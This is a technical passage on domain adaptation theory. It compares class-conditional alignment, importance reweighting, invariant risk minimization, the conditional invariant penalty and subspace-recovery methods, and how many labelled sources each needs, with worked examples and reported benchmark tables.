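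The conflict between marginal and class-conditional alignment also extends to more than two classes. If class proportions differ between domains and the class-conditional distributions of Z are linearly independent, no encoder can achieve both kinds of alignment. Linear independence means that no weighted sum of these distributions is zero unless every weight is zero. Without this condition, both kinds of alignment can hold. For example, suppose the distribution of Z in class 3 is an equal mixture of those in classes 1 and 2. Changing the class proportions from 30%, 30% and 40% to 40%, 40% and 20% then leaves P(Z) unchanged.

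Reweighting corrects the decision rule. In the example, the class weights are 1.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. With these weights, the source has the same joint distribution of Z and Y as the target, so the weighted source error is 0.1 for "always predict 1" and 0.2 for "predict Z". Luo and Ren prove that class-conditional alignment with the correct weights always gives the two domains the same best classifier. In practice, practitioners have to estimate the weights without target labels.

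Luo and Ren also argue that class-conditional alignment is necessary for P(Y|Z) to match. A simple version of their result follows from the chain rule of mutual information: if Z carries no more information about the domain than Y does, the mismatch in P(Y|Z) is at least as large as the mismatch in P(Z|Y). Without this condition, the conclusion can fail, as it does in the earlier example with a new mix of features. There, P(Y|Z) matches and P(Z|Y) does not, because Z carries more information about the domain than Y does.

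To test the theory, Luo and Ren removed some source examples from about half the classes and compared four methods. Their conditional alignment uses pseudo-labels in the target domain. The table gives target accuracy.

| Share of examples kept | Reweighting only | Marginal alignment | Conditional alignment | Conditional alignment and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.8% | 55.3% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
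| 50% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 72.8% |

Conditional alignment accounts for most of the improvement, and reweighting adds one or two points. Reweighting helps least in the 10% row, where the class proportions differ most, although we would expect it to help most there if it worked only by correcting for those proportions. Worse pseudo-labels and weight estimates under a severe shift could explain this.

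It may also be possible to correct the predictions without learning a new representation. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies generalized label shift for labels of any kind, under the extra condition that Z keeps all of X's information about the label in both domains. The ratio P_T(x, y)/P_S(x, y) is then a function of x times the class weight w_y, which implies that

P_T(Y=y|x) is proportional to w_y P_S(Y=y|x).

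In the example, an input with Z = 0 has source probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.69 and 0.31, as in the table above. Tasche suggests this approach as an alternative to representation learning, but it requires the source and target inputs to overlap, so it cannot replace an aligned representation for transfers such as synthetic to real images.

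### Good features that alignment excludes

Class-conditional alignment can exclude a feature that predicts the label equally well in both domains. In the example with a new mix of features, predicting Y = Z is right 90% of the time in both domains and is the best rule in both. But P(Z|Y) changes between domains, so Z violates the alignment condition. If Z were the only input, exact alignment would force the representation to be constant, and accuracy could not exceed 50% in the source or 74% in the target.

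A change in the mix of subtypes within a class causes a similar problem. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of early cases of an eye disease and 1% of advanced ones. If early cases make up 20% of diseased eyes in the source and 80% in the target, the overall miss rate rises from 2.8% to 8.2%, even though each stage looks the same in both domains. P(Z|Y=1) is a mixture of the distributions for the two stages, so if the representation distinguishes the stages, P(Z|Y=1) must differ between the domains. Forcing it to match could remove features that help separate early disease from healthy eyes.

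*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) gives an example with two source domains and an unseen target domain. The label is 1 when a hidden feature c is at least 0. The model observes x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is constant within each domain. Each range below denotes a uniform distribution.

| Domain | a | c when Y=0 | c when Y=1 | x₁ when Y=0 | x₁ when Y=1 |
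|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Source 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Target | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

The representation x₁ has the same class-conditional distributions in both sources, and the rule "predict 1 when x₁ ≥ 1.5" makes no errors there. In the target, the same rule correctly classifies only a quarter of the positives, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The representation x₁ − x₂ recovers c and allows perfect prediction in all three domains, but its class-conditional distributions differ between the sources.

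The guarantee does not cover this case, because P(x₁|Y) changes in the target. The case shows that a match among sources may not hold in a new domain, and that looking for such a match can favour the wrong feature.

Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the class-conditional objective is sound when the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every domain. But their experiment on synthetic "slab" data suggests that this may not be enough in practice. One feature had a simple linear relation to the label, with noise in 0% of examples in one source, 10% in the other and 100% in the target. The other had a more complicated but stable relation. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy in the target, compared with 53.0% to 63.1% for three marginal methods and 55.9% to 64.7% for their class-conditional versions. The researchers conjecture that the network learns the linear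 feature first and then satisfies the alignment penalty by shifting its distribution.

They propose matching individual objects instead of whole classes. An *object* is a set of inputs with the same stable features, such as photographs of one person from different angles. The training loss penalizes differences between the representations of inputs that belong to the same object. On the slab data, matching examples with the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy to 77.8%, although this uses information that is normally unavailable.

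When the objects are unknown, their method MatchDG learns which examples to pair. When models were trained on digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees and tested on digits rotated by 0 and 90 degrees, ordinary training scored 59.7%, random pairing within classes 63.8%, MatchDG 69.7% and pairing by true objects 80.4%. On chest X-rays, MatchDG did better than ordinary training on one of three target datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

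### Replies to these objections

Class-conditional alignment does not require the representation to keep the whole stable feature. In Mahajan and colleagues' example, a representation that is 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise equals the label in all three domains, so it satisfies the condition exactly. The example shows that alignment can allow a good representation, but not how training would find it, since x₁ fits the two source domains equally well. When the input does not determine the label, a good aligned representation may not exist.

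If subtype labels are available, one can also align the domains within each subtype. The target error is then at most the error rate on the worst subtype, however the mix of subtypes changes. In the disease example, the miss rate could not exceed 10%.

Wang and Veitch argue on causal grounds that the right alignment condition depends on how the data arise. In the retinopathy example, both the disease and the lighting affect the photograph. If only the association between disease and lighting varies across clinics, the features that lighting does not affect have the same distribution given the disease at every clinic, so class-conditional alignment is appropriate. When predicting disease from medical tests, some of which measure its causes and others its effects, the stable relation in their model is instead the probability of disease given the causes. Their argument does not cover a change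 in the mix of early and advanced cases, which alters P(Z|Y) even when the disease causes the features.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, note that existing frameworks assume an invariant representation exists but do not construct one. Their own approach requires less to stay the same. They let P(Y|X) change and look for a part of it that unlabelled target data can update.

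Their simplest example has a binary label and two input features, x₁ and x₂. For a given x₁, the average of x₂ is g₁(x₁) among positives and g₀(x₁) among negatives in every domain. If p is the target probability of a positive label given x₁, then the target average of x₂ given x₁ is p g₁(x₁) + (1 − p) g₀(x₁), and therefore

p = (E_T[x₂|x₁] − g₀(x₁)) / (g₁(x₁) − g₀(x₁)).

Source labels give g₁ and g₀, and unlabelled target inputs give the target average. If g₁ is 3, g₀ is 1 and the target average is 2.5, then p is 0.75. Within each class, the method assumes only that the average of x₂ given x₁ is the same in source and target, so the distribution of x₁ can change freely. If g₁ and g₀ are equal, x₂ provides no information and the formula cannot be used.

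### Continuous labels

In regression, where the label might be the angle of a head or the position of an object, class-conditional alignment means matching P(Z|Y=y) for infinitely many values of y, most of which never occur in the data. *COD* (Yang, Ren and Luo, 2024) extends the bound on the joint error to this setting, but counts a prediction as wrong unless it equals the label exactly. Almost every prediction of a real number is wrong by that standard, so the bound is usually close to 2 and not very informative.

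The same proof works better with an ordinary loss. Let r(y) be the average loss on examples with label y. Alignment makes r(y) the same in both domains, so the average target loss is at most the largest value of r(y), but that maximum can be very large. Suppose Z equals Y plus standard normal noise, and Y is normal with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in the source and 4 in the target. Under squared error, the best source predictor is Z/2, which gives r(y) = (y² + 1)/4. Its average loss rises from 0.5 in the source to 4.5 in the target, even though P(Z|Y) matches perfectly. The best target predictor, Z/2 + 2, has an average target loss of 0.5.

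To align all the conditional distributions together, Yang and colleagues use the *conditional operator discrepancy* (COD). They map representations and labels to longer feature vectors, as in MMD, and regress the representation's features on the label's features in each domain. COD compares the regression operators U and the covariances C of what the regressions leave unexplained:

COD² = ‖U_S − U_T‖² + tr[C_S + C_T − 2√(√C_S C_T √C_S)].

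If Z and Y are single numbers and the features are linear, U is the regression slope and C is the noise variance. With slopes of 2 and 1.5 and noise standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, COD² is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. Richer features capture nonlinear relations.

Yang and colleagues prove that a COD of zero implies matching conditional distributions if the features of Z and Y are jointly normal. The features cannot be exactly normal with the commonly used Gaussian kernel, because its feature vectors all have length 1 and a normal variable has no upper limit. They also change the signs of some terms before training, because the original loss pushes apart examples with similar labels within each domain. The modified loss is no longer a distance, so the proof does not apply to it.

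Computing COD requires target labels, so the method uses pseudo-labels instead. To make the early pseudo-labels more reliable, Yang and colleagues add a marginal alignment penalty, which can conflict with conditional alignment when the label distribution differs between domains. *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) adds importance weights to COD to account for this difference, but it also relies on pseudo-labels and a marginal penalty.

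Yang and colleagues tested their method on synthetic shapes (dSprites), head poses (Biwi Kinect) and robot-like 3D scenes (MPI3D). The table gives the mean absolute error, summed over the predicted quantities. DARE-GRAM, the strongest competing method, aligns the domains without using labels.

| Method | dSprites | Biwi Kinect | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.498 | 0.335 | 0.377 |
| DANN | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.283 |
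| DARE-GRAM | 0.164 | 0.260 | 0.160 |
| COD with marginal alignment | 0.134 | 0.205 | 0.192 |

Conditional alignment alone was less reliable. On two difficult dSprites transfers, COD without the marginal penalty had errors of 0.26 and 0.45, while marginal alignment alone had 0.18 and 0.26. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger errors to poor pseudo-labels. On four transfers from the other two benchmarks, COD alone did as well as marginal alignment or slightly better.

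## Why conditional matching needs labels from several sources

The guarantees of class-conditional alignment depend on a match with the target, which nobody can check without target labels. The argument for matching several labelled sources instead has four steps:

1. A direct comparison of P(Z|Y=y) in two domains requires examples with known labels from both.
2. The target has no labelled examples, so no such comparison can include it.
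3. One can therefore compare only labelled sources, and this takes at least two.
4. To conclude that the target matches too, one must assume that whatever stays the same across the sources also stays the same in the target.

With one source, every encoder satisfies the condition that P(Z|Y) is the same in all sources, so the condition cannot favour a good encoder over a bad one. Splitting the source by hospital, camera or year may help, since the parts can differ in ways that resemble the shift to a new domain. Each part also needs examples of every class being compared. A random split doesn't help because both halves have the same distribution.

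Data from a single source cannot determine which conditional distribution to match. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, point out that a model in which the inputs cause the label can produce the same data as one in which the label causes the inputs. For example, suppose X is normal with variance 1, and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1. The same joint distribution arises if Y is normal with variance 2, and X is Y/2 plus independent noise of variance 1/2. The first model suggests that P(Y|X) will stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes, while the second suggests that P(X|Y) will stay the same when the distribution of labels changes. Only data from other domains can show which is right.

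Step 4 is the weak point because it assumes that features that are invariant across varied sources are likely to be invariant in the target. Wu and colleagues, whose work on conditionally invariant components relies on this assumption, describe it as a hope. It fails in Mahajan and colleagues' example with two sources, where x₁ had the same class-conditional distributions in both sources but not in the target.

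### One stable feature and one that may flip

A model with two binary features shows what we can learn from additional sources. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a benchmark in which the colour of a handwritten digit is correlated with its label. The classes are balanced. Feature A, the digit's shape, matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. Feature B, its colour, matches the label a fraction b of the time, where b varies by domain and is 0.1 in the target.

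| b in the labelled sources | Change in P(B=1 given Y=1) | Does matching P(Z\|Y) exclude B? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No comparison possible | No |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | No |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes, with enough data |

With one source, predicting the label from B is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for A. Training therefore favours B, even though B matches the label on only 10% of target examples. Adding a second source in which B's correlation with the label has the opposite sign rules out relying on B. Ordinary training on the pooled data would also avoid B in this case, because B matches the label only half the time overall.

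If b is 0.9 in both sources, the second source adds nothing, and neither would more sources with the same b. If b is 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other, exact matching excludes B because its class-conditional distribution differs between them, even though B has the same sign in both. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two domains with different values of b are enough to find every invariant predictor in this model. They define invariance through P(Y|Z), but the result also holds for P(Z|Y), because the class-conditional probabilities are linear in b and a linear function that takes the same value at two different points is constant.

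Smaller differences take more examples to detect. The gap between 0.9 and 0.8 equals two standard errors when each source has about 100 examples per class. A gap between 0.9 and 0.89 requires about 7,500 per class from each source.

Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in the sources extends to a whole family of domains. Suppose that X and Y take finitely many values and that a setting θ, such as the brightness of the room, determines each domain's distribution. If the distribution only has to vary continuously with θ, a feature can be invariant across infinitely many sources and still change in other domains. For example, it may behave identically for every θ below 1/4 and change above it. This cannot happen if the distribution is an analytic function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around each point, because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is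 constant everywhere. Almost any two settings are then enough to identify the invariant features.

The same reasoning applies to P(Z|Y) if every class has positive probability. This partly supports step 4, but we cannot establish from source data that a new clinic belongs to the same analytic family as the old ones.

### The conditional invariant penalty

The *conditional invariant penalty* (CIP) turns the comparison among sources into a training loss. Let ε_m be the error in source m, M the number of sources, K the number of classes and D a distance between distributions, such as MMD. CIP minimizes

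(1/M) Σ_m ε_m + λ/(KM²) Σ_y Σ_{m≠m′} D(P_m(Z|Y=y), P_{m′}(Z|Y=y)).

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the optimal joint error. In practice, a smooth loss replaces the error rate, and each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of labelled examples from every source.
2. The classifier predicts their labels, which gives the average classification loss.
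3. For each class, the algorithm measures the distance between the representations from every pair of sources.
4. The encoder and classifier move so as to reduce the classification loss plus the penalty.

No step uses target data, so CIP also works for domain generalization.

In the two-feature example, λ affects whether training selects a classifier that uses only A or one that uses only B. Let D be total variation. When b is 0.9 and 0.8 in the two sources, the B classifier has an average error of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.05λ, while the A classifier has an error of 0.25 and no penalty. Training therefore selects A only if λ exceeds 2. When b is 0.9 and 0.89, λ must exceed 29. With a weak penalty, the classifier can still rely on B even when b differs between the sources.

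CIP makes no adjustment for the target's class proportions, although the best decision rule depends on them. Wu and colleagues add this adjustment in *importance-weighted CIP*, which has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h with CIP.
2. For each source, estimate the class weights w_y from the classifier's predictions on unlabelled target data.
3. Train a new encoder and classifier with the same penalty, but weight each source example by the weight of its class.

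The second step uses the fact that, under class-conditional alignment, h makes each kind of confusion at the same rate in both domains. Hence, for every predicted class i,

P_T(h = i) = Σ_j P_m(h = i, Y = j) w_j.

Target inputs give the left-hand side and source labels give the probabilities on the right, which leaves K equations for K weights. Suppose h predicts A, the source classes are balanced and 80% of the target is positive. The classifier then labels 65% of the target positive, and the equations are

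0.65 = 0.375w₁ + 0.125w₀  and  0.35 = 0.125w₁ + 0.375w₀.

Their solution is w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, the correct weights.

If h uses B instead, the same procedure gets the class proportions badly wrong. Because b is 0.9 in the sources but 0.1 in the target, h labels only 26% of the target positive. Solving the equations then gives w₁ = 0.4 and w₀ = 1.6, which implies that 20% of the target is positive. The flipped feature has reversed the estimated proportions, and this error can't be detected from the equations.

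An inaccurate classifier also makes the weights less reliable. With two balanced source classes, solving the equations can magnify errors in the estimated probabilities by a factor of 2 if h is always right, 4 if it is right 75% of the time and 20 if it is right 55% of the time. Wu and colleagues see no guarantee that repeating steps 2 and 3 would help. The reweighted classifier tends to be less accurate on the original source, and there is no reason to expect it to match the class-conditional distributions better, since it is trained with the same penalty.

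### A bound on the target error

Wu and colleagues' main bound has three terms. Let ŵ be the estimated weights and ε_m(ŵ) the weighted error in source m. Then

ε_T ≤ (1/M) Σ_m ε_m(ŵ) + (1/M) Σ_m max_y |w_y − ŵ_y| + Ψ,

where the weights differ from source to source. The first term is the average weighted source error, and the second is the largest error in the weights, averaged over sources. The last term, Ψ, measures how far the representation is from class-conditional alignment with the target. It is the largest change, between any source and the target, in how often some classifier in the chosen class gives a particular prediction to examples of a particular true class.

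To prove the bound, we first assume that the weights are exact. The weighted error in source m is then its error rate on each class, averaged using the target's class proportions. The target error is the same average of the target's error rates. Each target rate differs from the corresponding source rate by at most Ψ, so the two averages also differ by at most Ψ. Replacing the true weights with estimates changes the weighted error in a source by at most the largest error in its weights.

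If a classifier predicts B, and b is 0.9 in both sources and 0.1 in a balanced target, its weighted error is 0.1 with the correct weights. Ψ is 0.8, so the bound is 0.9, which is also the true target error. But the CIP penalty is zero, and we can observe only the source error of 0.1 during training.

A second theorem compares the trained classifier with the best one that uses conditionally invariant features. The trained classifier's extra error on the target is at most the sum of four terms: the penalty on the ideal classifier's representation, twice the average weight error, Ψ for the learned representation, and a term for sampling error. With a suitable distance D, the penalty and the sampling term shrink as the source samples grow. Ψ may not shrink, and it also appears in the bound on the weight error. So even with more examples from the same sources, we still need an argument that the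 sources resemble the target in the right way.

### How sources can cover the target's shift

Wu and colleagues provide such an argument for a model in which the label causes the inputs. Within each class, the inputs are normal with the same covariance in every domain, but their mean can shift. Let v_m be the shift in source m relative to source 1, and v_T the target's shift, for a given class. Their condition is that, for every direction u and every source m,

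[u·(v_T − v_m)]² ≤ ζ × the average of (u·v_j)² over sources j = 2, …, M,

for some finite number ζ. In other words, the target may differ from the sources only in directions in which the sources also differ from one another.

If the encoder is linear, then Ψ² ≤ 2 max ζΠ, where the maximum is over classes. Π is the average squared difference between the class mean of Z in source 1 and that in each other source, in units of the noise variance. CIP reduces Π, which can be measured during training, and the bound relates Π to Ψ, the unobserved mismatch with the target.

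Suppose photographs can vary in brightness and tint, and two source clinics have shifts (0, 0) and (1, 0), so they differ only in brightness. A third clinic with shift (3, 0) satisfies the condition with ζ = 9. If the encoder completely removes the difference in brightness, Π and Ψ are both zero, even though the third clinic is much brighter than either source. If Π is 0.001, Ψ can be as large as 0.13. A clinic with shift (0, 0.1) has only a slight tint, but no value of ζ satisfies the condition because the sources do not vary in tint.

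For the same reason, the number of sources must grow with the dimension of the shifts. A linear feature a·X is unaffected by a shift v only if a·v = 0. For each class, every source after the first adds at most one equation of this kind. If the target's class mean can shift in any of d independent directions, the condition therefore requires at least d + 1 sources.

For shifts drawn at random from a normal distribution, Wu and colleagues prove that a number of sources roughly proportional to d is also sufficient with high probability. With two classes and 95% probability, their formula gives about 40 sources when d is 10 and about 170 when d is 100. These numbers may be more than necessary, since the lower limits are 11 and 101. But even the lower limits are far above the handful of sources in most benchmarks, unless the shifts have a very low dimension.

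More varied sources also exclude more features, including some that would have helped in the target. Wu and colleagues show that the loss in accuracy is small if enough invariant features remain. In their binary model with balanced classes, if the class means differ by one standard deviation in each invariant feature, with independent noise, the best classifier has an error of 16% on 4 invariant features, 2.3% on 16 and 0.13% on 36. When few invariant features remain, a method that also uses the target inputs may do better. Wu and colleagues use the invariant features to check and repair such methods.

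### Invariant risk minimization

Another approach looks for a representation with a stable P(Y|Z). *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires a single classifier to be the best possible one for the representation in every source. With L_e as the loss in source e, it solves

minimize Σ_e L_e(h∘g), subject to h minimizing L_e(h∘g) in every source e.

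Kamath and colleagues note that, for squared or logistic loss with unrestricted classifiers, the IRM constraint holds exactly when the average label given Z is the same in all sources, wherever their representations overlap. With binary labels, this means that P(Y|Z) is aligned. IRM therefore also needs at least two labelled sources, because with one source the constraint only requires the classifier to perform well on that source.

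In the two-feature example, both approaches select A when the classes are balanced. If the class proportions differ between sources, IRM rejects A because P(Y|A) changes, even though P(A|Y) does not.

The opposite can happen with features whose frequency changes. Kamath and colleagues construct two features, X₁ and X₂, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂ in every domain, so both satisfy IRM's constraint. Predicting from X₁ gives a squared loss of 0.47 in every domain. The loss from X₂ ranges from 0.455 to 0.5 because X₂ is zero, and so uninformative, more often in some domains than in others. If the sources are domains where X₂ is rarely zero, IRM selects X₂, which has a higher loss than X₁ in other domains. Matching P(Z|Y) would reject X₂ and keep X₁, whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every domain.

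IRM's constraint is hard to optimize, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. It treats the encoder's output φ(X) as the prediction, multiplies it by a number w, and penalizes the squared derivative of each source's loss with respect to w at w = 1. For squared loss, the derivative is zero if the average of φ(X)(φ(X) − Y) is zero. This gives one equation per source, which is a much weaker requirement than the average label being the same across sources at every value of φ(X).

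Kamath and colleagues show that the weaker requirement can produce a worse predictor than ordinary training. In their example, A agrees with the label 90% of the time, and b is 0.8 in one source and 0.75 in the other. The table gives squared losses for the ideal solutions, assuming unlimited data and, for the practical version, an unlimited penalty.

| Method | Source, b = 0.8 | Source, b = 0.75 | Target, b = 0.1 |
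|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Adding sources with b above 0.72 does not change the practical solution. However, all three predictors have the same sign as A, so each classifies 90% of examples correctly in every domain. They differ only in how much B affects their confidence. With neural networks on Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training in the original setting, where colour was the stronger signal, and did about as well as it in this one.

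Sampling noise can also make an exact constraint fail. With sources at b = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates of A and B by at most half a percentage point to imitate finite samples. The version with an exact derivative constraint then learned to predict zero for every input. A finite penalty tolerates such noise, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength. CIP has the same difficulty, because exact matches almost never occur in finite samples and there are no target labels for tuning its penalty strength, λ.

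### When IRM has too few sources

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many sources IRM needs in a linear model. The label y is −1 or 1. Within each class, the stable features have the same normal distribution in every domain. The d unstable features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e² in domain e. The learner's input is an unknown linear mixture of all these features.

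Under mild conditions, the IRM solution uses only the stable features if there are more than d sources. If there are d or fewer sources and the means μ_e are linearly independent, the solution relies on unstable features because using them lowers the source error without violating the constraint.

Two sources can be too few when there are two unstable features. Suppose the means μ_e are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and all variances are 1. The combination u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 then has mean √2·y and variance 1 in both sources. Predicting the label from the sign of u is wrong only 8% of the time in these sources, but 99.8% of the time in a target with μ = (−2, −2). Both P(u|Y) and P(Y|u) match between the sources, so neither CIP nor IRM can rule out u. A third source with μ = (0, 0) would rule it out, since u would carry no information about the label there.

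If the variances differ, IRM can still fail where CIP would succeed. Suppose the second source has variance 2 instead of 1. Then the combination u′ = (z₁ + 2z₂)/√5 has mean 0.89y and variance 1 in the first source, and mean 1.79y and variance 2 in the second. The log-odds of a positive label depend on the ratio of mean to variance, which is the same in both sources, so P(Y|u′) matches and IRM accepts u′. But P(u′|Y) differs between the sources, so a penalty on the full class-conditional distributions would reject u′.

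Nonlinear encoders pose a harder problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that outputs only the stable features for examples near the centre of a source cluster, and all the features for other examples. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, and "near" meaning within about 14 of a centre, at most about four source examples in a million fall outside these regions, so IRM's penalty is tiny. In a new domain whose centres are far enough away, almost every example falls outside them, and the encoder outputs the unstable features too. If their correlation with the label reverses strongly enough, the error can exceed 97%.

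The same encoder would almost satisfy CIP, because its output has nearly identical class-conditional distributions in every source. The construction proves only that a bad solution exists. Whether training would find it depends on inductive bias, as with marginal alignment. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that sources covering nearly all possible domains could rule out such solutions, but ordinary training should then work about as well.

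### Using means, covariances and more classes

Later work needs fewer sources because it uses more of the information in the class-conditional distributions. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the same linear model as Rosenfeld and colleagues. They calculate which directions vary between sources and remove them, instead of training an encoder with a penalty. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduced the first two algorithms, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov.

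ISR-Mean averages the positive examples in each source. The stable features contribute the same amount to every average, so any differences between the averages come from the unstable features. The algorithm uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages differ, projects the data onto the remaining directions and trains a linear classifier on the pooled result. It needs d + 1 sources, as IRM does, but it always reaches the best solution to its optimization problem, whereas IRM may not. In the example with means (2, 0) and (0, 2), the averages differ along (1, −1). With only these two sources, ISR-Mean removes that direction and keeps u, the combination that later fails.

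ISR-Cov compares covariances instead. Let B be the part of the linear mixture that carries the unstable features into the inputs. The covariance matrices of the positive examples in two sources differ by

C₁ − C₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²) BBᵀ.

The stable features cancel in C₁ − C₂. If σ₁ and σ₂ differ, any direction a with (C₁ − C₂)a = 0 also satisfies Bᵀa = 0, so a·X contains only stable features. Two sources are then enough, however large d is.

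This does not contradict the linear growth in Wu and colleagues' model, where only the means shift and the covariance is the same in every domain, so ISR-Cov would learn nothing from those sources. ISR-Cov also needs the variance of every unstable feature to change between sources. The linear model ensures this by giving all unstable features the same variance within a domain. When the variances in two sources are close, sampling noise can hide the difference, so Wang and colleagues also combine the results from several pairs of sources.

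More classes can also reduce the number of sources needed. With k classes and E sources, the class means provide k(E − 1) differences between sources. If these differences are as independent as possible, ⌈d/k⌉ + 1 sources suffice. The table below lists the number of sources needed for 12 unstable features.

| Method | What it compares | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Best classifier in each source | 13 |
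| ISR-Mean, two classes with opposite means | Class means | 13 |
| ISR-Multiclass, two classes with unrelated means | Class means | 7 |
| ISR-Multiclass, four classes | Class means | 4 |
| ISR-Cov | Class covariances | 2 |

In the binary model with opposite means, the negative class repeats the information from the positive class, so a second class does not reduce the number of sources needed. The multiclass version also assumes that the same unstable features affect every class. A direction that varies among dogs then counts as unstable for cats too, even if it does not vary among cats in the sources. Wu and colleagues let each class shift in its own directions, so their condition requires the sources to cover each class separately.

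All these results assume unlimited data and a linear mixture. For images and text, Wang and colleagues apply the algorithms to the features of a trained network, where the theorems no longer guarantee success.

### Modelling the changes instead of excluding them

Ng and colleagues use several sources to learn how the distributions change, so that they can keep features that an invariance condition would discard. They assume that an invertible function generates the inputs from hidden variables, and divide the relevant ones into causes of the label (Z_c), effects of the label (Z_e) and other causes of those effects (Z_o). When the label is whether an image shows a horse, they suggest the horse's head as an example of a cause, a saddle as an effect and parts of the background as other causes. Any of their distributions may shift, and the prediction in the target is

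P_T(Y=y|X) ∝ P_T(Z_e|Y=y, Z_o) P_T(Y=y|Z_c).

The learner must estimate both factors on the right without target labels. The method assumes that a few parameters describe how P(Z_e|Y, Z_o) changes across domains. The learner uses the labelled sources to find the range of possible changes, then uses the unlabelled target data to select the version that fits the target. The method also assumes linear independence, which ensures that two different versions cannot explain the same target data.

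This replaces exact invariance with a requirement on the pattern of change. It plays a similar role to Wu and colleagues' covering condition, because the learner must be able to reconstruct the target's distribution from the variation among the sources. In both cases, the method can fail if the target changes in a way that no source does.

The number of sources needed remains a serious limitation. To separate the hidden variables, the theory requires 2n + e + 1 sufficiently different domains, where n is the number of hidden variables and e is the number of direct links between them in their dependency graph. With 10 variables and 15 links, this is 36 domains. Identifying the target distribution also requires a "sufficiently large" number of sources, but Ng and colleagues do not specify how many. They tested the method on Office-Home and PACS, which provide three sources for each target, while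 the theory requires at least five domains even with two unlinked hidden variables. Good accuracy on these benchmarks therefore cannot confirm that the theorem's conditions hold.

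## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal

A learner with a single labelled source has only unlabelled inputs as direct evidence about the target, and two targets that need opposite predictions can produce the same inputs. If the learner has several labelled sources, it can at least check whether P(Z|Y) matches among them.

### Two targets that look the same

Take any source and any distribution of target inputs, P_T(X). Give every target input a label, 0 or 1, and call the result T. Then reverse all the labels to get a second possible target, T′. Every prediction that is right in T is wrong in T′, so for every classifier h,

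ε_T(h) + ε_T′(h) = 1.

A learning algorithm receives the same labelled source examples and unlabelled inputs from P_T(X) whether the target is T or T′. It therefore produces the same classifier, or the same distribution over classifiers if it makes random choices. An algorithm with an average error of 5% on T has an average error of 95% on T′. Random guessing has an average error of 50% on both, and no algorithm can do better than that on both. The shifted intervals are an example, since the shift is the right encoder for one set of target labels and the fold is right for the other.

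If the two targets disagree on only a share r of the inputs, any classifier's errors on the two sum to at least r, so at least one error is r/2 or more. Suppose the targets disagree only on the 10% of a clinic's photographs that a new camera took, and nothing rules out either target. Then no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5%, even if it classifies all the other photographs perfectly.

A useful guarantee for a single source therefore needs an assumption that excludes T or T′, and the data cannot show which one to exclude. In the bounds from earlier sections, the assumption concerns a term that requires target labels, such as λ in the classic bound, η in Johansson and colleagues' bound or Δ in the bound for class-conditional alignment. Wu and colleagues call domain adaptation ill-posed in general because any algorithm, given any source data, does badly on some target. Ha and Chen add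 that if the shift can be arbitrary, even a few target labels are generally not enough, however much source and unlabelled target data one has.

Unlabelled target data can rule out some assumptions about the shift, but more than one may fit. Suppose the input is a single binary feature that agrees with the label nine times out of ten in a balanced source, and that it equals 1 for 26% of target examples. Under label shift, 20% of target examples are positive. Under covariate shift, 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or about 31%, are positive. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly. If the feature instead equalled 1 for 95% of target examples, label shift would be impossible, because no mix of the two source classes gives more than 90%. Covariate shift would still be possible, since it allows any distribution of inputs.

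### Which pairs of assumptions are enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d(S, T) and a small optimal joint error λ. A set of assumptions counts as sufficient only if some algorithm can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the best target classifier in H when the assumptions hold closely enough and the samples are large enough.

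| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small joint error | No |
| Small divergence and small joint error | Yes |

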